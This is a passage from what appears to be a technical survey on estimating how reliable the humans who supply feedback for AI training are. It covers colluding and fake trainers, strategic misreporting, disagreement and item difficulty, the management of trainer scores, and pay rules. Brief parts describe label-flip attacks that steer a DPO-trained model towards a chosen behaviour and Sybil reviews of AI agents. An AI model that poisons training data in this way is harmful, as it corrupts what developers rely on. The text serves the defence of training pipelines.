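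*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) simulated institutions that jointly train a medical model. They contribute model updates instead of judgements, but a majority can sway the result in the same way. Three rules designed to resist outliers failed when fake participants made up half of the group. Another rule, which gave no weight to participants with identical histories, kept its accuracy even when 60% were fake, until the simulated attacker adapted to it. Checking identities before participants join keeps out fake ones, but not real ones who send false information.

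Outside simulations, the clearest incidents involve public ratings. Jagabathula and colleagues cite evidence that users manipulated the popularity of advertisements and phishing articles, and that groups worked together to target products on Amazon. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined a public registry in which reviewers rate AI agents. On one of its blockchains, the researchers flagged 92.6% of the reviews as Sybil feedback. Reviews with a "proof of payment" were no more reliable, because reviewers could type anything into that field. These incidents were attempts to change public scores, and they don't show whether anyone has used the same methods to corrupt an AI system's training.

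A company that learns from its users' preferences faces a similar risk, since it hasn't vetted those users. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users answers from two models, one known to be better, and weighting each user by how well their choices reflect that difference in quality. This provides an outside check without an expert having to verify each item. It would still give a high weight to a user who chooses honestly on ordinary questions and lies about a few others.

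### Limiting the damage without finding the liars

Some methods assume that at most a fraction ε of the comparisons is corrupt and limit the harm it can do, without trying to identify the trainers responsible. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) gives a guarantee for several agents learning together, provided the data cover all the relevant behaviour. The bound on the loss grows in proportion to √ε, so cutting corruption from 4% to 1% only halves it. Duplicate accounts help an adversarial trainer only if they raise the share of corrupt comparisons, which is easy on a platform that lets each account submit the same amount of work.

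Most robust methods for training language models on a fixed dataset deal with random errors. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) points out that an attacker who can choose which comparisons to reverse may need to reverse only a few to steer the model towards a particular behaviour. An attacker who can only add new comparisons may need many. The paper proposes versions of DPO that withstand a limited number of reversals, including deliberately chosen ones.

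### Trainers who want their own way

Other trainers want the system to adopt their preferences rather than somebody else's, without making the training fail. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) predicts that annotators will act strategically once they understand how the system combines their answers.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a small example. Two people benefit from two possible actions as follows:

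| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second person | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 0.75 |

A system that maximises the total chooses A. If the first person pretends to dislike one feature of A, so that A appears worthless to them, the totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, and the system chooses B. The liar gains 0.25 and the other person loses 0.5. With more people, the damage can be far worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that under one existing method, a single strategic labeller can reduce the total benefit from almost the maximum to almost nothing.

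A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. In the worst case, any strategyproof method gives k labellers at most 1/k of the best possible total benefit, so ten labellers might get only a tenth. The proof builds on a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options.

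Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore aim only to make lying almost useless. Their algorithm fits a separate reward model to each labeller's comparisons and takes the median weight for each feature. If three labellers' weights for a feature are 2, 3 and 9, the median is 3, and it stays at 3 even if the third labeller exaggerates the 9 to 900. The average would jump from 4.7 to about 302. The algorithm also uses the worst case for anything the data leave uncertain.

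With d features and n comparisons per labeller, a labeller can gain at most an amount proportional to √(d/n) by lying, provided their comparisons cover the range of possible behaviour. With k labellers, the total benefit falls short of the best possible by roughly √(d/k) + k√(d/n), leaving out constants, logarithms and coverage. Adding labellers shrinks the first term but enlarges the second. If the number of labellers doubles, each must supply four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same. The proofs also assume that everyone's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the system can adjust those features independently. The work includes no test of the algorithm on real labellers.

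Payments are another option. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses a scheme from economics that charges participants for the loss their reports cause others. Kleine Buening and colleagues, however, consider payments impractical in many real applications.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that a system can be strategyproof if it settles each question by a vote that counts only which side people take, so exaggerating achieves nothing. One such rule follows a randomly chosen person on each question. It can lose almost all of the possible benefit when a few people care intensely and most others mildly prefer the opposite. But Wojtowicz and colleagues found that it lost only a limited share on real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations,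 trolley problems and language-model answers.

These guarantees do little against the colluders described at the start of this section. They cover a person who misreports alone, but not a group that plans its answers together. They also remove only the incentive for trainers to lie about their preferences, and a saboteur who wants the training to fail can report that preference truthfully.

Estimating reliability can weaken the protection against adversarial trainers. For the random rule, Wojtowicz and colleagues require the developer to fix each trainer's weight before any answers arrive. If the system calculates the weights from the answers, a trainer can gain influence by agreeing with everyone on questions they don't care about, then use that influence on the questions they do care about.

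## Is a trainer who disagrees with the others unreliable?

Four of Ivo's six answers make sense if he wants the cups left on the table, because he would then honestly call it wrong to grip a cup and right to turn away from the sink. His approval of the dropped cup is harder to explain. The reliability scores described so far would still count the four answers as errors, because the scores are based on the assumption that each question has one correct answer and that anyone who gives a different one is mistaken, careless or lying. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) notes that models descended from Dawid–Skene attribute disagreement to unreliable annotators, not to ambiguous items.

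### Hot coffee and iced coffee

In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated two people who compared coffees served at different temperatures. One loved iced coffee and the other hot coffee. Each pair went to one of them at random, and the dataset recorded which coffee won but not who chose it. A model trained on these answers as if they came from one person learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither of them enjoyed.

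Lukewarm coffee can win because it is both people's second choice. Suppose each person picks their favourite over lukewarm 73% of the time, but picks lukewarm over the other person's favourite 95% of the time. If each makes half of the comparisons, lukewarm beats iced coffee in (27% + 95%)/2, or 61%, of them, and beats hot coffee just as often. The Bradley–Terry model then gives lukewarm the highest score, and more answers from the same two people would only make that result more certain.

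Dumoulin and colleagues found the same effect in a language model. One simulated annotator preferred short sentences and the other preferred long ones, and the trained model wrote many sentences of medium length. When a single simulated annotator liked both short and long sentences, the model learned to write both. The harm therefore came from treating two people as one, not from the variety of tastes. The researchers separated the two coffee drinkers without knowing who gave which answer, but the same method failed in the sentence-length experiment.

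A trainer may disagree with the others because they want something different, and reliability weights don't solve this problem. If three people like hot coffee and one likes iced, the iced-coffee drinker looks unreliable, and a system that allows negative trust could treat that person's votes for iced coffee as votes against it.

### A correct answer for each group

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, keep the reliability scores but allow each group of annotators its own correct answer to each item. Like MACE, their model estimates how often each person answers without judging the item, and it assumes that they otherwise give their group's answer. The developer has to supply the groups.

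In simulations by Ivey and colleagues, 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, gave five labels to each of 500 items. NUTMEG's estimates of the annotators' competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, which assumes one answer for everybody. Ivey and colleagues warn that a developer who relies on a model that makes this assumption could mistake good annotators who really disagree for bad ones.

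Estimating a separate answer for each group takes more labels. When the minority made up 30% of the annotators, NUTMEG recovered the minority's answers with 92% accuracy from five labels per item. When it made up 10%, NUTMEG needed more than 15 labels per item to reach the same accuracy. At 10%, five randomly chosen annotators include no one from the minority on 59% of items, so recruiting deliberately from each group would take fewer labels.

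On real ratings of politeness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted demographic groups' ratings better than classifiers trained on majority or MACE labels did. For offensiveness, no method was significantly better than another. Ivey and colleagues think people disagreed about offensiveness in ways that did not match the demographic groups. For example, some people may object to an encouraging remark because it contains a swear word.

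In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Their demographic and psychological traits also explained little of the variation in ratings, about 2%, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. People's own earlier ratings were more useful. After seeing 100 ratings by one person, GPT-4.1 predicted that person's other ratings with an average error of 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 after seeing the group's average ratings and 26.3 after seeing none. Modelling individuals therefore helps on contested questions, but it requires many answers from each person and still leaves large errors.

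### Hard questions

People also disagree because some questions are hard. GLAD, a 2009 model that Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues described in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, estimates a skill for each trainer and an easiness for each item:

P(correct) = 1 / [1 + exp(−skill × easiness)].

The log-odds of a correct answer are therefore skill times easiness. The formula has the same form as the scaled model of preference comparisons, with skill in place of β and easiness in place of the score difference. Easiness is always positive, and as it approaches zero, even the best trainer's accuracy approaches chance.

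| | Hard items (easiness 0.5) | Easy items (easiness 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer with skill 1 | 62% correct | 95% correct |
| Trainer with skill 2 | 73% correct | 99.8% correct |

A developer might sensibly send the hard items to the more skilled trainer and the easy ones to the other. The skilled trainer might then score 73% and the other 95%. A system that ignores difficulty would rank the skilled trainer second and give their votes a third of the weight of the other's. GLAD can correct this, but only if the trainers' items overlap, directly or through other trainers. Otherwise it cannot distinguish a skilled trainer with hard items from an unskilled one with easy items.

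Whitehill and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 simulated images, half of them hard. All 50 simulated labellers were right about every easy image. On hard images, good labellers were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of the images, Dawid–Skene 8.4% and majority voting 11.2%.

Ignoring difficulty distorted the weights here even though everyone judged the same images, and so the same number of hard ones. Averaged over all images, the good labellers are 97.5% accurate and the bad ones 77%, so a single reliability score for each labeller gives a bad one a third of a good one's weight. On the hard images, where the weights matter, a bad labeller should get about an eighteenth of a good one's weight.

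GLAD combined the answers of 20 Mechanical Turk workers who judged whether smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment. It matched certified experts on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for the majority vote. Whitehill and colleagues did not run Dawid–Skene on these photographs, so some of the gain may come from weighting the workers rather than from modelling difficulty.

GLAD still assumes that each question has one correct answer, so it can treat a contested question as a hard one. If a crowd splits evenly between preferring hot and iced coffee, GLAD can fit the split by setting the question's easiness near zero, as if everyone had guessed.

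### Experts outside their subject

A question can be easy for one trainer and hard for another, but GLAD uses one easiness value per item for all trainers. *The Expertise Problem* measured what a system loses by ignoring such differences. Daniels-Koch and Freedman simulated four teachers, each reliable in a different region of the task, and trained agents with PEBBLE on their comparisons. They sent each comparison either to a random teacher or to the one who knew most about it. The table shows the average final reward over five runs.

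| Task | Random teacher | Most expert teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 396 | 756 |
| Two-legged walking | 259 | 890 |

The walking result is clear, but the pole-balancing results varied so much between runs, with standard deviations above 330 for both methods, that the difference could be due to chance.

The four specialities were spread evenly across the task, so a single reliability score for each teacher would hardly help in choosing between them. The system did not have to learn what each teacher knew, so the experiment measures only how useful it is to know each teacher's speciality.

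No teacher was reliable on comparisons between clips from two different regions. Daniels-Koch and Freedman used fewer of these comparisons by favouring pairs of similar clips on which several versions of the reward model disagreed. This raised the average rewards slightly, to 794 and 939. Asking questions that some teacher can answer may sometimes help more than giving less weight to poor answers.

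### When everyone makes the same mistake

Agreement among trainers can mislead a system as badly as disagreement can. Suppose five trainers are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. The table shows how often their majority is right and the reliability a system would estimate from their agreement.

| How the five trainers make mistakes | Majority is right | Inferred reliability of each |
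|---|---|---|
| Independently | 84% | 70% |
| All wrong on the same fifth of items, independently on the rest | 79% | 90% |
| Always on the same items | 70% | 100% |

As the trainers share more of their mistakes, the majority becomes less accurate, but the system rates each trainer as more reliable. In the middle row, adding more trainers with the same misconception could not raise the majority's accuracy above 80%. A sixth trainer who was always right would disagree with the others wherever they shared a mistake, so the system would estimate this trainer's reliability at about 80%, lower than anyone else's.

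Trainers can make the same mistake without copying or colluding, because they may have learned from the same outdated textbook or followed the same misleading instructions. Modelling item difficulty doesn't help, because GLAD also assumes independent errors. When an item fools every trainer, they all agree, so GLAD estimates that the item is easy.

### Answers with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question something more basic, which is whether people's answers express preferences at all. They distinguish four kinds of response:

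- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no opinion but answers anyway.
- A constructed preference is a judgement made on the spot, which a different wording might have changed.
- A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the process, such as a confusing task or a response the rater didn't read.
- A genuine preference reflects what the person values, though it may not be fully settled.

If an answer is a non-attitude, neither pooling it with others nor modelling the individual will help, because there is no preference to find.

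Some of Ghafouri and colleagues' evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. They found 44 cases in which one person had rated the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These labels are interpretations of the content, and because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases, the proportions can't be generalized to all ratings. Their broader count of 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM is weaker evidence because only 65 of those pairs had identical responses. In the others, people may simply have liked one response better.

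Wording also affected the PluriHarms ratings. For three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistent raters affect verdicts about harm. They calculated how much each PluriHarms rater's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided this by how much their scores varied across randomly chosen prompts. They split the 100 raters at the median of this ratio. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority verdict, with 50 as the cut-off for "harmful". They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

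The paper's appendix supports a lower figure than 18.6%. Filtering out the less consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%). Counting only that half's votes changed 11 verdicts (7.3%), and the 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two percentages.

Even this figure may not measure the effect of removing bad answers. The more consistent half gave scores 13 points higher on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign that inconsistency biases the verdicts towards leniency. But the prompts range from harmless to dangerous by design. A rater who scores each prompt by how dangerous it is may vary as much within a theme as across themes, and so look inconsistent, while a rater who gives every prompt about self-harm a high score looks consistent. Many prompts are also borderline, so removing a random half of the raters would probably change some verdicts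 too, and the researchers did not make that comparison.

People also use rating scales differently, which matters when the verdict depends on a cut-off at 50. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked experts to judge the same Chinese paintings by comparing them in pairs and by rating them from 1 to 5. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when based on pairs (0.795, where 1 is perfect agreement) than when based on ratings (0.697). Some apparent disagreement therefore comes from how people use the scale rather than from how they judge the paintings.

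Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether filtering or weighting feedback by consistency improves a reward model. Their work with repeated and reworded questions still gives good reason to check whether a person has a stable view before treating their answer as an error or a reflection of their values.

### When to look for a single answer

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) places labelling tasks on a spectrum from factual to subjective. At the factual end, disagreement comes from inattention or unclear instructions, and the developer should try to resolve it. Disagreement at the subjective end is useful information that should be kept.

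Pooling feedback suits questions of fact, such as whether the robot broke a glass or whether a dose of a drug is safe. Modeling each view of the correct dose separately would preserve the mistakes and any lies. For matters of taste, such as coffee or writing style, pooling can produce something nobody wants, so it is better to model groups or individuals.

Safety is harder to place on the spectrum because people legitimately disagree about borderline harms. Li, Mire and colleagues argue for safety systems that adapt to different people's values. That is reasonable when the person who sets the standard also bears the risk. When other people bear it, as with instructions for a weapon, personal standards would let the most permissive user decide for everyone. A single rule makes more sense in those cases, but someone still has to decide whose standard it should follow, and they can't determine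 that from reliability scores.

Many tasks mix both kinds of question. For example, the answer to "Which summary is better?" depends on both accuracy and style. If the developer asks about them separately, the system can pool the answers on accuracy and keep each answer on style linked to the trainer who gave it.

### Telling an error from a dissent

The developer can rarely tell from a single answer why a trainer disagreed. The easiest way to collect more evidence is to repeat some questions after a delay. If a trainer slips at random on one yes-or-no question in five, there is an 80% chance that they will correct a slip when they see the question again. A trainer who holds a different view will probably repeat their answer.

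Asking annotators for reasons can help distinguish mistakes from reasonable disagreement. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators judged how 500 pairs of sentences were logically related and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. In a second round, they judged whether the reasons were valid. According to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), this round took place two months later, under blinded conditions. If annotators reject their own earlier reason, the label was probably a mistake. If the others accept the reason for a minority label, the item probably has more than one defensible answer. Writing and judging reasons takes far more work than choosing a label, so the method suits a sample of disputed items better than a whole dataset.

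The pattern of agreement across many questions also helps. If there is one set of correct answers and trainers make independent errors, a single pattern explains who agrees with whom, so Parisi and colleagues needed only the leading eigenvector. A strong second pattern suggests a second set of answers. Anthropologists who infer shared beliefs from agreement check for a second pattern before scoring anyone's knowledge, and Crowd-PrefRL found its minority of users through a similar split.

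| Why the trainer disagreed | Same question later | Stated reason | Agreement with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slip | Usually corrects the answer | Withdraws it | No stable group |
| No opinion | Answer varies | Vague or missing | No stable group |
| Different values | Same answer | Others may find it defensible | Agrees with people who share the values |
| Misconception | Same answer | Contains a factual mistake | Agrees with people who share the mistake |

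When several trainers disagree with the rest, repeating questions and looking at who agrees with whom cannot show whether they have different values or share a misconception. Their stated reasons can show this, but only if someone who doesn't share the misconception checks them. Trainers who collude can also repeat their answers and prepare plausible reasons, so these checks work best on trainers who are trying to be honest.

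## What can reliability estimates tell the people who run the system?

A system that estimates reliability produces a score for every trainer as well as a trained agent. Yamagata and colleagues argue that these scores add a second layer of safety. If some trainers score low, a manager can retrain or replace them, or look for a fault in the reward function, the states or the actions given to the agent. No manager took part in their experiments, so anyone tracing a low score to its cause has to reason from how the method calculates it.

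### Finding the fault behind a low score

A reward that ignores broken glasses lowers the scores of trainers who object to breaking them. States that omit relevant details can also lower the scores of good trainers. Suppose the cup-clearing robot cannot tell a full cup from an empty one. A careful trainer calls a fast turn "right" when the cup is empty and "wrong" when it is full, but the agent records both labels under the same state and action. If the cup is full half of the time, the numbers of "right" and "wrong" labels are equal, and the formula for C becomes (P₁ + P₀)/2, which is always 0.5. A perfect trainer then gets the same score as someone tossing a coin.

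Missing actions also distort the scores. If the robot has no way to slow down, a trainer may correctly call every available action "wrong". The method assumes that one of those actions is best, so it counts at least one label as a mistake.

A manager can separate these faults from bad training by comparing the trainers with each other as well as with the reward. Suppose two trainers both score 0.3 on moves near the glasses. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.3² + 0.7², or 58%, of those moves. If they agree on 82%, as two independent trainers with C = 0.9 would, they are probably responding to something that the reward leaves out. They might also share a misconception or have planned their answers together, so somebody has to look at the moves. This is urgent because a system that relies on the scores will be reversing both trainers' labels.

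| Pattern | Possible causes | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| One trainer, low everywhere | Swapped buttons, misread instructions, carelessness, hostility | Watch the person label a few items; add gold questions |
| One trainer, low in one region | Lack of expertise, selective lying, or a problem nobody else has noticed | Ask for reasons; have a specialist judge the disputed items |
| Many trainers, low in one region | Missing state information, no good action, faulty reward, unclear instructions | Replay those moves with the trainers; measure their agreement with each other |
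| Many trainers, low everywhere | Reward or labels with the wrong sign, faulty interface | Test a few moves whose correct answer is obvious |
| Sudden fall for one trainer | Someone else using the account, a new shortcut such as a chatbot | Compare answer patterns and response times before and after |
| Sudden fall for many trainers | New instructions, interface or reward | Undo the change for some of the trainers |
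| Gradual fall | Fatigue, or harder items | Mix in items from an earlier period |

The last row often has an innocent explanation. As an agent improves, its clips become more alike. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a trainer who picks the better of two clips 88% of the time when they are two points apart will do so only 62% of the time when they are half a point apart. A manager tracking raw accuracy would therefore see it fall steeply even though the trainer had not changed.

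Low scores for many trainers at once are a useful warning only if the system checks trainers against something other than each other. MTIRL and Dawid–Skene check trainers against each other, so trainers who all object to the same fault in the task would set the standard and score well, while those who disagreed with them would score low. High scores in such a system are not evidence that the task is well designed.

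### How much a short record is worth

A manager needs to know how precise a score is before acting on it. Suppose somebody has checked some of the trainer's answers, and that before the check every reliability from 0 to 1 was equally plausible (the Beta(1, 1) prior used earlier).

| Record | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% range | Chance that C is below 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 correct out of 10 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.48 to 0.94 | 12% |
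| 80 correct out of 100 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.71 to 0.87 | below 0.01% |

Both trainers got 80% right, but the first trainer's true accuracy could be anywhere from excellent to close to guessing. When a system infers the correct answers instead of checking them, the uncertainty is even greater than these ranges show. With RGPO, the lowest scores went mainly to people who had labelled very few comparisons.

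Short records are particularly misleading when a developer ranks many people. Suppose 200 trainers all have C = 0.8. Each week, the developer checks ten answers from each trainer and dismisses anyone with five or fewer correct. About seven people would fail in the first week through bad luck. After ten weeks, the developer would have dismissed about 57 of the 200 equally good trainers.

Preference comparisons require many more checks, because a careful annotator may disagree with the expert who checks the answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* calculates how many answers an expert must inspect to tell a fully careful annotator from one who guesses on a fifth or a tenth of items. On three of four datasets, the expert needed to inspect 100 to 500 answers, even with the best possible test. If an annotator produces 1,000 comparisons a week, the expert would have to inspect a few hundred of them each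 week, which means repeating a large part of the labelling.

The paper proposes showing annotators some pairs twice and measuring how often they repeat their choice. If an annotator judges carefully with probability η and otherwise guesses, then

P(same answer twice) = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2,

where δ allows for careful people who change their minds. With δ = 0.1, someone who is always careful repeats 95% of their answers, and someone who guesses on a fifth of items repeats 86%. About 60 repeated pairs would make that gap twice its standard error.

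Suppose an expert checks the answers instead, and careful people split 75 to 25 on every pair. The expert would agree with the first annotator 62.5% of the time and with the second 60%, and it would take about 1,500 checks to see the difference equally clearly. But repeating pairs only helps identify people who guess at random. It would miss someone who always prefers the longer text, because their answers are perfectly consistent.

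### When reliability changes

A long record can also hide a recent decline. If a trainer with 900 correct answers out of 1,000 starts to guess, their overall average will take another 1,000 answers to fall from 0.90 to 0.70. The running average that Yamagata and colleagues use gives less weight to older behaviour. Once it has settled, the weight of the old record halves about every 35 updates, so the same fall takes about 35 updates.

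Faster forgetting makes the score less precise. If each update came from one checked answer, this running average would be at most as precise as a plain average of about 100 answers, which has a standard error of 0.04 at C = 0.8. It would soon show that a trainer had started to guess, but it might never show a drop from 0.90 to 0.87.

A developer can keep both a trainer's recent score and their long-term record. The recent score is better for weighting today's answers, and the long-term record is fairer for decisions about the trainer's job. A large gap between the two is a reason to ask the trainer what has changed.

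### Retraining, dismissal and the right to object

Mistakenly lowering a trainer's weight usually does little damage, and later answers can correct it. Mistakenly dismissing the trainer is worse, because that person loses an income and gives no more answers that could correct the score.

A cautious rule is to act against a trainer only when the whole 95% range lies below the required level. Suppose the level is 0.7. Five correct answers out of ten give a range of 0.23 to 0.77, so the developer should collect more evidence. Fifty out of 100 give 0.40 to 0.60, which is clearly too low. The cause could still be swapped buttons or poor instructions, so retraining is a sensible first step unless there is evidence of cheating.

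People who work through apps already face decisions of this kind. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, describe how companies use algorithms to hire workers, assign tasks, set pay and fire people. Algorithms can also take away work without firing anyone. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, describes freelancers who stay on a platform for months while invitations from clients gradually stop. A trainer whom a system stops asking for feedback, without telling them, likewise has no visible decision to challenge.

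The European Union's Platform Work Directive addresses some of this. It gives platform workers the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, but all except four missed the deadline (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*, 2026).

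For an appeal to be meaningful, the developer has to keep the disputed items, the trainer's answers and the verdicts used to score them. Appeals can also give the developer information that a score can't. For example, a trainer who explains, "I marked that turn wrong because the cup was full," has identified the missing state information.

### Whom to ask next

Managers can also use reliability estimates to decide who should answer the next question. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, give a rule for preference comparisons. For a given pair of items, the system calculates how each trainer's possible answers would change its estimate of the reward, then chooses the trainer with the smallest expected error afterwards:

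expected error = sum over possible rewards w and answers I of P(w) × P(I | w, β) × error after answer I.

β is the trainer's rationality in the scaled Bradley–Terry model. The rule's choice of trainer depends on what the system needs to find out, so it doesn't always choose the one with the highest β. The table compares a trainer who never makes mistakes with one who has β = 1, in two situations where the system considers both possibilities equally likely. The figures are the expected squared error in the estimate of A's lead over B.

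| What the system does not know | Before asking | After asking the perfect trainer | After asking the trainer with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether A is 3 points better or 3 points worse | 9 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Whether A is better by 1 point or by 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |

In the second situation, the perfect trainer will choose A whatever the size of its lead, so that trainer's answer doesn't help to estimate the lead. The other trainer chooses B 27% of the time if the lead is one point but only 5% of the time if it is three. A choice of B is therefore strong evidence that the lead is small, and a choice of A is weak evidence that it is large.

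Barnett and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation of restaurant recommendations. The 21 trainers, with β spaced evenly from 0 to 4, compared restaurants that differed in cleanliness, spiciness and whether they suited vegans. Over 100 questions, averaged across 100 repetitions, using the rule gave a more accurate estimate of the reward than always asking the most rational trainer, always asking one with β = 1 or choosing at random. The rule first selected highly rational trainers, who could show which of two restaurants was better, and later selected less rational ones, whose mistakes helped to show how much better it was.

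The advantage depends on people making mistakes exactly as the model assumes. If an otherwise perfect trainer presses the wrong key on 10% of pairs, no matter how different the items are, the mistakes contain no information about the size of the difference. Barnett and colleagues also gave the system every trainer's β and assumed that all trainers wanted the same thing. In practice, deliberately asking a less accurate trainer makes sense only if the system's operators have good evidence about how that person's errors vary with difficulty.

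*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* also lets the system decide when to ask. At each step, the system either acts, which earns a reward it cannot see, or takes a penalty to ask a chosen trainer. In one example, it recommends conferences to a student and can ask three professors which types of paper are most relevant. It plans several steps ahead and asks only when an answer is likely to improve later recommendations. Over 20 versions of the task, it earned more reward on average than methods that asked for a fixed period and then stopped. A variant that could decide when to ask but not whom typically failed to identify the best conference.

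This test made choosing the right professor unusually valuable. One professor answered at random, one was almost always right, and the third had β = 0.01, so it would choose correctly only 52% of the time even when relevance differed by seven points. The fixed-period methods learned from this third professor, so they had little chance to learn accurate relevance scores. The size of the advantage is therefore weak evidence of how much choosing between trainers would help with a group of fairly competent people.

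A second experiment simulated a vaccine trial, with COVID-19 tests in place of human trainers. Symptom surveys cost $1.20 and were the least accurate, antigen tests cost $42, and laboratory PCR tests cost $62 and were the most accurate. The algorithm identified the best vaccine with few tests. A method that never tested anybody earned slightly more reward on average because it avoided the cost of testing, but it could not learn which vaccine worked best.

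The system can estimate a trainer's unknown β from the log-odds of that trainer's choices, as described earlier. In a simulation with β values of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. An error of that size is small enough to distinguish a good trainer from a nearly random one, but too large to rank two good trainers.

A developer can choose the question and the trainer together. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) proves that its method of choosing both estimates the reward better than methods that choose only one of them or choose at random.

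But selection also affects future scores, because a trainer whom the system seldom asks may keep a mistaken one, just as MADDM's advisers can. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* warns that estimates of rationality could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, and that biased estimates would lead a system to ask some groups too rarely. It suggests auditing the estimates and placing fairness constraints on who gets asked. Assigning a fixed share of questions at random would also give every trainer a chance to correct a wrong score.

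### When pay depends on agreement

Trainers behave differently once their scores affect their pay. If a developer rewards trainers for agreeing with each other, they have a reason to predict the answer most others will give instead of judging the item.

Suppose 90% of the robot's moves are good and every honest trainer has C = 0.8, with independent errors. An honest trainer says "right" about 74% of moves, and two honest trainers agree on 68%. Someone who always presses "right" will therefore match an honest trainer on 74% of moves. If the developer pays for each match, that person will earn more than a trainer who judges the moves honestly.

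Peer prediction is a family of payment rules designed to prevent this without gold questions. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) describes a rule that Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed in 2013. A trainer earns a one-point bonus for agreeing with a partner about the same move, and loses one point if their answer about a second move matches the partner's answer about a third. Agreement between answers about different moves cannot come from judging either move, so the penalty cancels what a trainer could earn just by giving the common answer. Trainers do not know in advance which moves will count for the bonus.

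| What the two trainers do | Average pay for agreement alone | Average pay under peer prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Both judge honestly | 0.68 | 0.68 − 0.615 = 0.065 |
| One always says "right", the other is honest | 0.74 | 0.74 − 0.74 = 0 |
| Both always say "right" | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Both judge, then reverse every answer | 0.68 | 0.68 − 0.615 = 0.065 |
| Both copy the same chatbot, which has C = 0.8 | 1 | 1 − 0.615 = 0.385 |

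Pressing "right" every time now earns nothing. Honest trainers earn little because almost all the moves are good, so the developer may have to pay a lot per point to make judging worth the effort. In a more balanced example from Shnayder and colleagues, where the two answers are about equally common, honest people agree 70% of the time and earn 0.195.

Because of the sign ambiguity, the rule still pays two reversed trainers as much as two honest ones. It pays two people who copy the same chatbot about six times as much as an honest pair. Trainers could earn just as much as the copiers by agreeing to base their answers on any visible feature that varies between items, such as which text is longer. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite a proposal to check a random share of answers against the truth. They also assume that trainers care only about their pay, so the rule does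 not deter someone who wants the training to fail. The rule can also penalise an honest minority. For example, someone who likes iced coffee will lose points when paired with people who prefer it hot.

Recent work has also applied peer prediction to AI models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores a language model by how much its answer helps predict other models' answers, and reports that the method resists deception. This result does not show how paid people would respond to such a rule. Shnayder and colleagues report that experiments have given conflicting results on whether people drift towards uninformative answers. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) warns that rewarding effort may disadvantage people with little time, few resources or little familiarity with the task.

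Bonuses based on gold questions avoid paying trainers for agreeing with each other, but a single pass mark encourages them to do just enough to pass. Pay that rises in proportion to the measured quality of their work rewards every improvement. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares the two schemes by how much the developer loses because it cannot observe effort directly. Going from 25 checks to 100 reduces that loss by a factor of about 2.4 with a pass-mark bonus and by a factor of four with proportional pay. No payment rule that uses the same checks can make the loss shrink at a faster rate than proportional pay. The result is theoretical, and a trial that paid real annotators in both ways would show whether they respond as the model predicts.

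If a system weights answers using scores that depend on agreement between trainers, those scores should not also decide pay. Trainers who learned to predict the consensus would more often make the same mistakes, which would inflate their scores.

### What a high score cannot certify

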